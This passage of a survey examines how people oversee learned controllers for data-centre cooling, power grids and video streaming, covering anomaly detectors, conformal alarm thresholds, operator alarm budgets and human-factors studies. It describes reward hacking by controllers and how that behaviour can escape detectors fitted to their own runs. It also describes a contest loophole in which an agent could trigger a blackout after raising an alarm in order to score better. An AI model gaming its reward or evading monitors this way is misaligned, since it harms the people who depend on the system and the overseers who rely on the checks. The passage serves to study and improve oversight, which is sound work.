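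EvalXRL has no results yet, but it predicts that at least one method will make repairs worse for at least one fault, by drawing attention to something true that isn't the cause. This could happen with the faulty temperature sensor. A saliency method would probably show that the controller relies heavily on temperature, which is correct but is also what a good cooling controller should do. A coding agent might then change the policy even though the sensor is at fault.

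Even good results would not show that the methods help people. A coding agent reads tables and text differently from an engineer looking at a display, and EvalXRL gives the agent the source code and the ability to retrain the controller. Control-room staff have neither, and they may only need to know whether to trust the controller for the next hour.

### Controllers that are readable from the start

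Metis and VIPER both let engineers run the distilled tree instead of the network. The explanation then matches the controller, because the tree serves as both. The tree version of Pensieve added 0.06 seconds to the loading time of a web page, compared with more than nine seconds for the network.

Trees are also easier to verify than neural networks. Bastani's team calculated how far the measurements in Pong could change before the tree chose a different action. This took less than three seconds for each of five game states. The same check on a neural network took between 12 seconds and nearly 11 minutes for four of the states, and was still unfinished after an hour for the fifth.

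Training a tree directly, with no network to copy, is harder. A direct method that Bastani and colleagues tried reached only about half the maximum score on the pole-balancing task. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out, however, that a copied tree performs badly when it can't represent the network's policy well. It also criticises existing direct methods because they can't use powerful models such as neural networks.

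Size is the main obstacle to using readable decision trees on power grids. A tree needs at least one final branch for each action it can choose, so a tree that could choose any of the 65,000 switching actions on the 2020 contest grid would be far too large to read. CORDIS reports that the European project on grids, railways and air traffic has combined reinforcement learning with decision trees. It describes the combination as easier to interpret but gives no figures.

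Engineers can also make only part of the controller readable, as with the stock targets in Alibaba's ordering policy. For a grid, a small tree could decide when to act and which region needs help, and a network could then suggest a few switching actions for a simulator to check. Operators could read and correct the tree themselves, but they would still have to test the network. Even a tree short enough to read can affect the grid in ways that nobody would foresee from reading it.

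## How can abnormal behaviour be detected while the controller runs?

Engineers mostly test and inspect a controller before deploying it. Once the controller is running, an anomaly detector can monitor its inputs, its actions and their outcomes. A fault may be visible in only one of these.

A controller can hide a sensor fault by responding to the false readings. For example, Rachum and colleagues plan to include in their repair benchmark a faulty sensor that makes a data-centre cooling controller's temperature readings 5°C too high. Suppose the target is 24°C. When the fault starts, the reading jumps to 29°C, and the controller cools the air until the reading returns to 24°C. The air is then really at 19°C, but the reading looks normal and the only symptom is wasted electricity. A sensor that read 5°C too low would hide overheating in the same way.

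### Inputs unlike the training data

A separate alarm limit for each measurement would miss this fault, because every reading stays within its usual range. A detector can do better by considering the measurements together. The Mahalanobis distance, one of eight detectors that Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, compare, is in its basic form

$$z = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)$$

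Here $x$ is the list of current measurements and $\mu$ is their average in normal operation. The matrix $\Sigma$ records how much each measurement varies and which ones rise and fall together.

Suppose a second sensor hangs in the same aisle. Both normally average 24°C with a standard deviation of 3°C, and their correlation is 0.95. After the fault, one reads 24°C and the other 19°C. The 19°C reading is only 1.7 standard deviations below average, so it is unremarkable on its own. But the two sensors normally agree, and with a 5°C gap between them, the pair has a distance of 28.5. If the readings follow a normal distribution, only 1 per cent of ordinary pairs have a distance above 9.2.

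This distance assumes that normal readings form a single oval cloud. A density score, $-\log \hat p(x)$, does not. It estimates $\hat p(x)$ from how many normal examples lie close to the current one, so it can handle a building that has separate day and night patterns. However, it needs far more data as the number of measured variables grows. Both scores show only that an input is unusual, but the controller may still handle it well.

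### Actions unlike a trusted policy's

If people have already judged another policy acceptable, a detector can give both policies the same observation and compare their choices. Let $P$ be the learned policy's probabilities for each action, $Q$ the trusted policy's, and $M$ the average of the two. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is

$$\text{JSD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a P(a)\ln\frac{P(a)}{M(a)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a Q(a)\ln\frac{Q(a)}{M(a)}$$

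The divergence is 0 when the policies agree completely and about 0.69 when they have no action in common. If the learned policy turns up the cooling with probability 0.9 and the trusted one with probability 0.1, and both otherwise leave it alone, the divergence is 0.37. The Hellinger distance, $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a (\sqrt{P(a)}-\sqrt{Q(a)})^2$, also measures how much the policies differ, on a scale from 0 to 1.

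In 2022, Pan and colleagues used these measures in a detection task that accompanied their study of reward hacking. One researcher labelled policies of different sizes as acceptable, problematic or ambiguous according to their true reward, and the team dropped the ambiguous ones. The trusted policy was a small or medium-sized network with a reasonable true reward. Each detector ran an unknown policy in the simulator, measured its distance from the trusted policy at regular steps, and summarised the distances by their mean or their range (the gap between the largest and the smallest). Each score below is the chance that a detector ranks a problematic policy above an acceptable one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

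| Fault in the reward | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic: wrong weight | 10 (7) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Merging traffic: only part of the road measured | 16 (9) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Merging traffic: speed instead of journey time | 23 (7) | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Bottleneck: wrong weight | 12 (9) | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
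| COVID: political cost left out | 13 (6) | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

Each detector scored below 0.6 on at least one case. How the distances were summarised probably explains some of this. In the COVID simulation, the problematic policies brought in restrictions early, so they may have differed from the trusted policy on only a few of the 200 days. Averaging over all the days would shrink such a difference, but the range would preserve it. If a policy instead differed slightly all the time, the average would reflect the difference better than the range.

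There are also very few policies. Seven problematic and three acceptable policies form only 21 pairs, so the gap between 0.81 and 0.76 in the top row comes from a single pair. More fundamentally, distance from a trusted policy does not measure harm. A policy differs from the trusted one whether it has found a better way to merge traffic or blocks the slip road.

### Outcomes unlike the forecast

A detector can also predict what will happen next and compare the prediction with what happens. For the cooling system, a forecaster could estimate the air temperature from the servers' power use, the weather and the cooling power. After the fault, the forecast would be 19°C while the sensor read 24°C, an error of 5°C at every step. If ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 2°C, an alarm set to sound at an error of 10°C would sound on fewer than 1 per cent of these steps.

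A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up small errors that keep pointing the same way:

$$g_t = \max(0,\; g_{t-1} + e_t - \nu - k)$$

Here $e_t$ is the forecast error at step $t$, $\nu$ is its normal average and $k$ is an allowance that pulls the total back towards zero when nothing is wrong. With $\nu = 0$, $k = 1$ and an alarm threshold of 20, the faulty sensor adds about 4 per step and sets off the alarm after about five steps. A sensor that drifted slowly towards the same error would take longer to catch.

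Ensemble disagreement needs no observed outcome. Engineers train several forecasters on different samples of the same data and measure how much their predictions vary:

$$z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \left\lVert \hat s^{(m)}_{t+1} - \bar s_{t+1} \right\rVert^2$$

where $\hat s^{(m)}_{t+1}$ is forecaster $m$'s prediction of the next state, $\bar s_{t+1}$ is the average prediction and $M$ is now the number of forecasters. They tend to agree where they had plenty of training data and to disagree where they had little. But they can all be confidently wrong together.

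### Which detectors would catch the faulty sensor?

| Detector | Likely response |
|---|---|
| Separate limits on each reading | None |
| Mahalanobis distance or density | Alarm, if the inputs include a related measurement such as a second sensor or the cooling power |
| Divergence from a trusted policy | None, if both policies receive the same wrong reading |
| Ensemble disagreement | Usually none, because the readings resemble the training data |
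| Forecast that starts from the sensor's last reading | A large error at a sudden jump, then little; perhaps nothing if the drift is slow |
| Cumulative sum of errors in an independent forecast | Alarm after several steps |

Experiments on similar faults support this pattern. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested a simulated moon lander whose recorded readings arrived several steps late. Each late reading had been correct a moment earlier, so it looked normal. On the same scale as the table of Pan's results, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.50, ensemble disagreement 0.52 and the error of a one-step forecast 0.69. Shuffling some readings in time instead, which broke the links between them, raised the scores to 0.60, 0.67 and 0.90.

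### Uncertainty signals for video streaming

An early test of live detection involved Pensieve, the controller that chooses video quality. Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave it a way to hand over to a simple rule based on how much video the player had already downloaded. They compared three triggers:

- **Unfamiliar inputs.** A novelty detector summarised recent network speeds by their average and spread, and compared them with the training data. It triggered the handover after three unfamiliar results in a row, so that one odd measurement would not be enough.
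- **Disagreement about actions.** Five copies of Pensieve, trained from different random starting points, proposed actions. The system discarded the two most unusual proposals and measured the differences among the rest.
- **Disagreement about value.** Five networks estimated the future reward of a single Pensieve policy, and the system compared their estimates in the same way.

The experiments used six sets of network speeds, two from real mobile networks and four artificial. When the training and test data came from the same set, Pensieve beat the simple rule every time. In the 30 mismatched combinations, it usually lost to the rule and sometimes did worse than choosing quality at random. All three triggers improved its average, median and worst results on the mismatched data. They also reduced its performance somewhat on familiar data, because they sometimes handed control to the simple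 rule unnecessarily.

Disagreement about actions worked worst, with an average result below random choice. Rotman and colleagues suspect that the five copies had learned different but equally good policies, so they disagreed even on familiar networks. Because the team had set all the triggers to perform equally well on familiar data, this one activated only when disagreement was high. The novelty detector had the best average and worst-case results, while disagreement about value had the best single result. The novelty detector also trained in under eight seconds, compared with about eight hours for each extra copy of Pensieve.

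### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Simple detectors have performed well against elaborate ones. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) uses just two statistics: the average over a run and a measure of similarity to a summary of the training data. It was on average about five percentage points more accurate than strong existing methods and needed about one six-hundredth of the computation.

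Mittag and colleagues' moon-lander test was part of a larger comparison of 15 detectors in six simulators, including walking robots and a video game. The main results cover four faults: noisy readings, missing readings, a sudden shift in the readings and a stuck actuator. The best detector scored 0.958, and the strongest established method scored 0.917. The gap was widest for the mildest faults, at 0.923 to 0.827. The established method uses an ensemble of forecasters and takes the smallest error among their sampled predictions as its anomaly score.

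The winning detector estimated how likely each change was, given the controller's action, using one model that ran forwards in time and another that ran backwards. It compared this estimate with the usual value at that point in a run and averaged over 20 steps. A version without the backward model separated faulty from normal steps about as well and raised the alarm two steps sooner, so the researchers recommend that version.

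Their scoring method casts doubt on some earlier results. Detectors' scores often rise during a run even when nothing is wrong, so comparing scores before and after a fault can make a useless detector look good. When the researchers labelled the later part of fault-free runs as faulty, eight of the 15 detectors appeared to detect a fault. The main results avoid this problem by comparing each faulty run with a fault-free run at the same moment.

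The winning detector took 11 steps on average to raise an alarm, but it also flagged about 5 per cent of normal steps. That is less than twice as fast as flagging 5 per cent of steps at random, which would raise the first alarm after 20 steps on average.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

A controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. A detector that wrongly flags 1 per cent of normal steps would raise about 2.9 false alarms a day, or more than 1,000 a year. At the 5 per cent rate in Mittag's study, it would raise about 14 a day. If a real fault occurs once a month and the detector with the 1 per cent rate always catches it, about 86 of every 87 alarms are still false. These alarms would soon exhaust an attention budget, which limits how often a controller may call for its operator's attention. If each of the 186 lines on the larger L2RPN grid had its own detector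 with a 1 per cent rate, they would raise more than 500 false alarms a day in total.

Requiring three flagged steps in a row, as Rotman's team did, prevents fewer false alarms than it would if errors were independent. Errors tend to cluster, because an unusual afternoon stays unusual for hours. With independent errors, the chance of three in a row would be one in a million, or about one false alarm in nine and a half years. If each false flag has a 50 per cent chance of being followed by another, the rule gives a false alarm about every three days.

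Engineers can raise the alarm threshold instead, but real faults then take longer to trigger the alarm. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag and colleagues set the threshold for an ensemble of forecasters at the highest score in a set of normal data. This detector was the best of eight at separating faulty steps from normal ones, but on average it took 272 of the 334 steps left in the run to raise the alarm. In the later study, where 5 per cent of normal steps exceeded the threshold, it took 12.5 steps. The two studies used different mixes of faults and simulators, so the threshold explains only part of the difference.

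A more sensitive check can also make ordinary service worse. *SafeLink-Agent* (2026) adds a program that changes a learned video controller's requests when they break a safety rule. For one controller on Starlink satellite connections, the share of sessions with severe stalls fell from 12.33 per cent with a fixed rule to 11.01 per cent with a version that adapted to risky conditions, but the overall viewing-quality score also fell by about 1 per cent.

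### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction sets the alarm threshold for any of these scores so that false alarms stay below a chosen rate $\alpha$. Engineers record $n$ scores in normal operation and set the threshold to the score in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, counting from the smallest. With 999 recorded scores and $\alpha = 0.01$, the threshold is the 990th score. The next normal score has at most a 1 per cent chance of exceeding it, however poor the underlying forecaster is.

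The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed faults. It also holds only on average, and *Is novelty predictable?* (2023) stresses that it does not apply to any particular case. A detector with a false-alarm target of one per cent could sound continuously through the worst heatwave and still meet that target, because one per cent of a year is about three and a half days.

The main assumption is that the recorded scores and the new one are exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. Measurements over time rarely satisfy this, since a hot hour usually follows another hot hour. *Control of dynamical systems with neural networks* (2025) calls the assumption particularly restrictive when engineers have only one continuous record, as plant operators usually do. In *Neural Barriers* (2026), an obstacle-avoiding controller learned as it ran, and its prediction ranges reached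 their intended reliability only after about 1,000 samples. Those samples took ten seconds to collect, but at one every five minutes they would take about three and a half days.

A controller's actions also break the assumption. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) points out that the policy in use leads to states that differ from those in the recorded data. Suppose forecast errors exceed the threshold on 1 per cent of steps at medium fan speed and on 10 per cent at low speed. The old controller used low speed 5 per cent of the time, so its overall rate was 1.45 per cent. A new controller that uses low speed half the time raises the rate to 5.5 per cent, and false alarms from about four a day to 16, although the building and the forecaster are the same. If engineers also used the recorded data to design the new controller, the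 data helped determine which conditions that controller will meet. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) analyses this problem for designed proteins.

If engineers know both policies, they can reweight the old records:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid x)}\,\ell\right]$$

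where $\ell$ is 1 for a false alarm and 0 otherwise. In the example, each record at low fan speed counts ten times. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use such weights to limit how far a new policy may depart from a safe one. They also correct for a subtler bias, which arises when engineers estimate the risk of many policies and pick the boldest one that looks safe. Their tests involved medical questions and molecule design, among other tasks, but no physical equipment. The formula assumes that the new policy meets the same situations as the old one. When actions change later situations, the weights multiply from step to step, and a few records soon dominate the estimate. Reweighting also can't help with actions the old controller never took.

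Another remedy is to move the threshold while the system runs, an approach that *Conformal Online Learning of Deep Koopman Linear Embeddings* (2025) describes. In its simplest form,

$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta\,(\text{miss}_t - \alpha)$$

where $q_t$ is the threshold, $\eta$ sets the size of each adjustment, and $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the threshold and 0 if it didn't. This keeps the long-run rate of alarms near $\alpha$ even when conditions change, but it can also hide a fault. With $\eta$ at 1°C, $\alpha = 0.01$ and a threshold of 2°C, the sensor's 5°C error would trigger four alarms if ordinary errors were negligible. By then the threshold would be almost 6°C, and the detector would treat the fault as normal. Engineers who use this method should therefore also watch the threshold itself. CORDIS lists conformal prediction among the methods under development for European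 grids, railways and air traffic, but reports no detection results.

### Reward hacking that looks normal

Mittag and colleagues fitted their detectors to clean runs of the same policy they then monitored. "Clean" means only that nobody had introduced a fault, so the policy itself may have behaved badly from the start. Rachum's plans include a cooling controller that saves energy by repeatedly changing its settings, and it would do so in every clean run. A density score would rate these swings as ordinary, and a forecaster would learn to predict their effects. If engineers later repaired the controller, the detector might well flag the repaired behaviour as abnormal.

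The same would happen with the grid controller that kept three lines out of service to cancel attacks. Its records show those lines open week after week, so a detector fitted to them would not flag this as abnormal. A recommender's detector would likewise treat last month's level of hostility in the feed as normal. More data from the same controller would make this worse, because the behaviour would look even more typical.

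Comparing a controller with others avoids part of the problem. In *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026) search for network conditions in which a learned controller does much worse than the best of several conventional ones. For example, on a fast link with occasional packet loss, the learned congestion controller Sage achieved 94 per cent less throughput than a conventional program. The researchers turn such cases into short rules about current measurements, which flag a risky state and slightly adjust the controller's action. The first set of rules closed 79 to 85 per cent of the worst performance gaps found in three controllers, including Pensieve, without harming performance in normal conditions.

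This method finds incompetence more reliably than reward hacking, because it scores all the controllers with the same reward. A controller that exploited a flaw in that reward would outscore the conventional ones, so the search would find nothing to correct. To catch reward hacking, engineers need a measurement that the reward leaves out, such as how many minutes each server rack spends above its temperature limit. They also need to base the alarm level on what the equipment can tolerate rather than on the controller's usual behaviour.

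## Can a controller warn its operator, and do operators respond well?

An anomaly detector monitors a controller from outside, but a controller can also raise an alarm itself, for instance when it has simulated every action in its repertoire and none clears an overload. The alarm communicates very little, since it is a single wordless signal sent in one direction. Its value depends as much on the operator as on the controller, because even a perfectly timed alarm is useless to someone who has stopped reading alarms or no longer remembers how to run the grid by hand.

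### A contest with a limit on attention

*Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a round of the L2RPN contest that added this kind of alarm and drew 100 participants. The designers took a third of a standard 118-node grid and divided it into three regions. An agent could switch lines and change generation as before, and could also raise an alarm naming the region where it predicted trouble. If agents had instead shown a confidence figure beside every action, an operator would have had to keep watching the figures.

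To stop agents from raising alarms all the time, the contest gave each one an attention budget $\alpha$:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \alpha_t - 1 & \text{if the agent raises an alarm} \\ \min(3,\ \alpha_t + \mu) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\mu$ is about 0.005 per five-minute step, or 1.5 a day. Each alarm uses 1 unit of the budget, and an agent that has less than that left has to wait. It can therefore raise at most three alarms in quick succession, and then has to wait about 16 hours for the next. This limit is tight enough that the detector in the earlier example, with its 2.9 false alarms a day, would use up a full budget in a little over two days.

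An agent scored 100 for alarms if it got through the week without a blackout. If it failed, it could still earn up to 100 by raising an alarm between 10 and 60 minutes beforehand. An alarm 35 minutes ahead scored highest, because the designers thought this would let an operator study the problem and make an informed decision. An agent lost a third of the points if it named the wrong region. A blackout without a valid alarm scored −200, so an agent that completed 16 of the 24 test weeks and raised no valid alarm before its eight failures would average zero. The alarm score made up 30 per cent of the total, and the cost of running the grid made up the rest.

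No person took part in these runs, and an alarm changed nothing on the simulated grid, so the contest measured whether agents could predict their own failures rather than whether warnings prevent blackouts. The rules also made reward hacking possible. An agent that expected to fail soon could have raised an alarm, caused the blackout itself 35 minutes later, and scored far better than if it had failed without warning. Marot and colleagues saw no sign of this in the weeks that the two best agents failed.

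### How well did the agents predict their failures?

Those two agents, Xd_silly and SupremaciaChina, each completed 16 of the 24 weeks. Xd_silly gave a valid alarm before five of its eight failures and SupremaciaChina before four. They also raised an alarm before each of the other seven failures, but six of these came ten minutes before the blackout, which was too late to count, and one came 75 minutes before, which was too early. The late alarms often followed an attack on an important line, which left the agent little time to detect the problem.

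The agents decided when to raise an alarm in different ways. Xd_silly used a neural network to predict line loadings, searched for sequences of up to four actions, and simulated the best candidates. It raised an alarm only if no sequence cleared the overload. SupremaciaChina raised alarms mainly by rule, when it detected overloads and disconnected lines, and partly using a model trained to judge whether an alarm was appropriate. It did not plan ahead. It raised 0.78 alarms a day, compared with 0.63 for Xd_silly, and had too little of its alarm allowance left to raise another 10 per cent of the time, compared with 1.5 per cent for Xd_silly.

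This mattered in one January week, when SupremaciaChina used the last of its alarm budget 75 minutes before it failed, then made a long series of switching moves that took the grid far from its normal layout. Xd_silly got past the same point with four actions, nearly finished the week, and had enough budget left to give 20 minutes' warning before it failed. But saving alarms was not always the reason for good timing. In two other weeks, both agents ran out of budget at about the right moment, and Marot and colleagues think the agents would probably have raised another alarm if they could.

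### Did the alarms name the right region?

The published scores make it possible to check this, although they don't fit the formula printed in the paper. If an agent raises its alarm $g$ minutes before a failure, the printed score is

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{|35 - g|}{25}\right) F$$

where $F$ is 1 for the right region and about two-thirds for a wrong one. The scores of all nine valid alarms fit a version in which the timing term is squared:

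$$S = 100\left(1 - \left(\frac{35 - g}{25}\right)^2\right) F$$

| Minutes before failure | Valid alarms | Published score | Printed formula: right / wrong region | Squared formula: right / wrong region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 | 24 | 20 / 13 | 36 / 24 |
| 20 | 2 | 42.7 each | 40 / 27 | 64 / 42.7 |
| 35 | 2 | 66.7 and 100 | 100 / 67 | 100 / 66.7 |
| 40 | 2 | 64 each | 80 / 53 | 96 / 64 |
| 45 | 2 | 56 each | 60 / 40 | 84 / 56 |

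On this reading, only one of the nine alarms, raised by Xd_silly in a June week, gave the right region. The paper doesn't state this count, which is calculated from its published scores, but the count is consistent with its remark that both agents got the location wrong in two of the weeks. Guessing among three regions would average three correct answers out of nine, and would get one or none right about 14 per cent of the time. The agents' result is therefore not clearly worse than guessing, but it gives no sign that they could locate the trouble. An operator who trusted the alarms would usually have started by studying the wrong part of the grid.

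### Why good controllers are harder to warn about

Marot's team also tested simple alarm rules on two other agents, one that did nothing and one that simulated many possible actions and took the best. Neither agent completed any of the 24 test scenarios, so there were 24 failures per agent for the rules to predict. The basic rule raised an alarm when a line was out of service and another was overloaded. An improved rule also simulated the loss of each line the opponent could attack, and raised an alarm if that loss would cause a serious overload.

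| Alarm rule | Valid alarms, passive agent | Valid alarms, active agent |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 14 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| Improved | 21 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

If an agent does nothing, a line outage combined with an overload will usually end in a blackout, so the rule only has to recognise a grid in trouble. The active agent often fixes the overload, so the alarm was unnecessary and used up part of the budget. The remaining failures, which its simulations didn't solve, tend to have less obvious causes. A good warning therefore depends on predicting what both the controller and the grid will do.

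As a controller improves and its easy failures disappear, an alarm rule based on them becomes less useful, and engineers have fewer real failures from which to build a better one. Marot and colleagues suggested using a learned alarm instead. AI4REALNET, the European project on grids, railways and air traffic, has been developing tools of this kind. Bessa's *AINETUS* lists, as part of the project's software, a program that predicts when an AI agent will fail. Bessa gives April 2026 as the planned integration date but no figures for the program's accuracy.

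### What happens to people who supervise automation

In the attention budget, each alarm uses up the same amount of an operator's attention, which then recovers at a steady rate. Real attention also depends on what else the operator is doing and on whether the last few alarms were worth reading. The budget also has no term for skill, and that omission may be the bigger problem.

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". The more a system can do, the less practice its operator gets, yet the operator still has to take over when the system fails, which is often when the job is hardest. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) connect this with a loss of *situation awareness*, a person's grasp of what is happening around them. When an alarm sounds, an operator who has been watching a program switch lines may still have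 to work out which ones are out and why, which they would already know if they had been doing the switching.

In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) measured part of this effect with 204 students in a simulated air traffic control task. The students had to spot pairs of aircraft that would come too close and send one higher. The automation only highlighted pairs at the same altitude on converging paths for half the students, while for the rest it resolved the conflicts itself. In both groups it missed the same six of 30 conflicts, which the students had to catch without help.

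The students with more automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the missed conflicts, though they caught about as many of them and raised fewer false alarms. That delay would matter little on a grid with 15 minutes to clear an overload, but it could matter a great deal for two aircraft in conflict.

These failures also occurred twice every half hour, which regularly reminded the students that the automation was unreliable. A grid operator might go months without seeing a failure. The experiment lasted only a few hours, which is long enough for attention to wander but too short for skills to fade.

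The students rated their workload, fatigue and trust every three minutes. The odds of catching a missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75 for each point that workload rose above a person's own average on a ten-point scale, and by a factor of 1.40 for each point of fatigue. Rising trust went with better detection, although warnings about over-reliance might suggest the opposite. Perhaps people who understood how the automation behaved both trusted it more and knew when to check it. But an earlier experiment by the same group had linked rising trust to slower responses and found no effect of workload, so a control room shouldn't yet adjust its automation according to such ratings.

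### Studies with working operators

Professional operators have habits and knowledge that students lack. *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of the busy line through Schiphol Airport in the Netherlands with 26 railway staff: 13 traffic controllers, who set routes, six network controllers, who reschedule trains, and seven drivers. They worked through several delays and a larger disruption, first with today's trains and then with trains that drove themselves under a driver's supervision.

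Average workload rose from 3.0 to 3.6 on a seven-point scale. The increase was mainly in the control room, as the drivers' workload hardly changed. When trains ran late, the traffic controllers' rating rose from 2.8 to 3.6 and the network controllers' from 2.2 to 3.3. Staff normally handle a delay by adjusting when a route is set, but the automated trains followed the planned times, so somebody had to replan their paths. The planning software did not help with the resulting conflicts. Average trust in automation fell from 3.5 to 3.2 out of 5 over the day.

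The automated runs always came second, and staff said that knowing the scenarios made the runs easier, so the comparison may understate the extra work. But unfamiliar workstations and simulator faults may have added to the workload. The researchers also couldn't measure performance, because of technical problems, or simulate a serious incident. The study shows that automation can move work from one group of people to another, but not how well either group would cope if the automation failed.

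Some of the drivers wanted the display to show what the system was about to do, such as when it would start braking, because they would remain responsible for the train and could be blamed for the system's errors. Their request is relevant to any controller without language, since a number or a mark on a map could show this as well as a sentence.

AI4REALNET has funded similar work in a grid control room. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested all eight senior operators who used GridOptions, TenneT's advisory tool. The operators worked through 11 small tasks, such as finding the overloaded lines and opening the plan that would relieve them. Four needed no help, nobody failed a task, and the average score was 90 out of 100. Trust was lower, at 69.

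These are good results for the tool's design, but they provide little evidence about oversight. Only three operators rated the workload, and the researchers had picked two of them for their excellent results on the tasks. More importantly, the test had no case in which the tool gave poor advice, as Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge, so an operator who accepted every plan without thinking could have scored just as well.

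*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) reports that British air traffic controllers noticed poor decisions when they watched two automated agents in a simulator. Neither agent could talk, but the rule-based one, Hawk, marked the other aircraft that affected its next instruction. The optimiser, Falcon, did the same and also drew its full plan for each aircraft. In one case, Hawk treated a slower aircraft as a risk because another was catching up with it. The controllers considered the 12-knot difference in speed negligible and concluded that Hawk was too cautious.

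So a display without words let experts diagnose a fault in the agent's reasoning. But they couldn't explain why Hawk kept steering one aircraft that could have gone back to its own navigation, and they found Falcon's plans informative but a lot to take in. Seeing the reasoning did not make the experts trust it. One described a growing "amount of negativity" as an agent repeatedly failed to plan early, which is a sensible response to a weak agent. The findings are preliminary and based on comments, not measurements, so they don't show whether the displays helped people catch more errors.

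### Alarm floods and the time left to act

One fault on a grid can set off many alarms, so the operator may have to find the important message in a long list. The attention budget limits only the controller's own alarms, and the operator also receives alarms from all the other equipment.

Fallon (2026), in *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC*, reports that alarm management was a problem in simulator training with staff from four American utilities, and that moving between workstations made it worse. The suggested remedies are to use the same terms everywhere and to link each alarm to a help file. The trainers also found that questions about situation awareness missed much of what operators were thinking, because operators went straight from what they saw to what they would do. An alarm that named a possible action, or the time left to take one, might suit them better than one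 that only named a region.

*Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, AI4REALNET) defines the *last time to decide* as the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. Suppose a line will trip at 10:00. If a power station needs 25 minutes to change its output, the operator must decide by 9:35, but a switching move that takes two minutes can wait until 9:58. An alarm at 9:45 would be valid under the contest's rules but too late for the power station. A better score would depend on which remedies were still available when the alarm sounded.

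The most useful kind of help also depends on how far ahead operators are planning. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, listened to TenneT operators think aloud as they worked. A day ahead, operators have time to compare plans but face uncertain forecasts. In real time, the problem is clear but they need one workable plan quickly. The researchers propose that an operator working in real time should set limits, such as one region and an answer within five minutes, and let the program search within them. This would let the operator instruct the program without language, but nobody has yet tested the design in an emergency.

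### Does oversight work, or does it decay?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that current ways of building and using AI agents make people worse at overseeing them. Frequent requests for approval cause "approval fatigue", in which people approve without looking closely. People also tend to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, especially if they see it before forming their own view. They also get less practice at the work they are supposed to judge. Operators' lapses can also distort what a controller learns from overrides.

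Their paper is about agents built on language models, which produce far more text than anyone can review. That part of the argument is weaker for a grid controller, which might propose a few switching actions a day. The concern about lost practice applies at least as strongly, because the controller takes over the task that the operator must be able to resume.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, are more hopeful. They define oversight as deliberate work by people with the training, time and authority to intervene, and judge it by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. In its least demanding form, people take over when the system fails or reaches its limits. Detecting errors in a system that appears to be working is harder, and getting people and the system to do better together than either would alone is harder still. They also warn that badly designed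 oversight can make people responsible for harm they have no means to prevent, which is close to what the Dutch train drivers feared.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Mitchell and colleagues also want better design, including deliberate pauses that make people think, staff rotation, and procedures that preserve skills. The earlier vending-machine experiment supports both papers, because workers who could override the algorithm freely did worse than those who had to choose their overrides carefully. The papers mainly disagree about whether good design can hold off the decline for years, and none of the operator studies lasted long enough to test this.

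Control rooms could test whether operators' oversight decays by planting simulated faults in training sessions, some with an alarm from the controller and some without. If operators caught 90 per cent of the faults in the first month and 60 per cent two years later, their oversight would have decayed. About 32 faults in each period would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop of that size. The same sessions could compare remedies, such as regular shifts without the controller. CORDIS reports that AI4REALNET has drawn up 62 performance measures and 12 test scenarios, with procedures for measuring operators' workload and trust, but gives no results from operators. Workload and trust ratings would be useful, but they can't replace a count of the faults operators catch.

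Training should also cover the learned controller's weaknesses. *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) recommends teaching air traffic controllers what automated agents do well and badly, and protecting the controllers' own expertise. In Fallon's programme, staff sort examples that a model classified correctly and incorrectly until they can recognise its typical mistakes. Grid operators could do the same with recordings of past failures, including those in which the alarm named the wrong region.

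None of this helps with controllers that set sending rates or rank feeds, because they make decisions too fast for anyone to act on an alarm. For these, Gaube and colleagues describe a slower kind of oversight, in which people look for patterns over days or weeks and then redesign or retrain the system. Reviewers have time to think and to check a sample of cases by hand before they look at the system's own figures. But they can only prevent later failures, after some people's calls have already dropped or their feeds have filled with abuse.

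## Can a language model speak for the controller?

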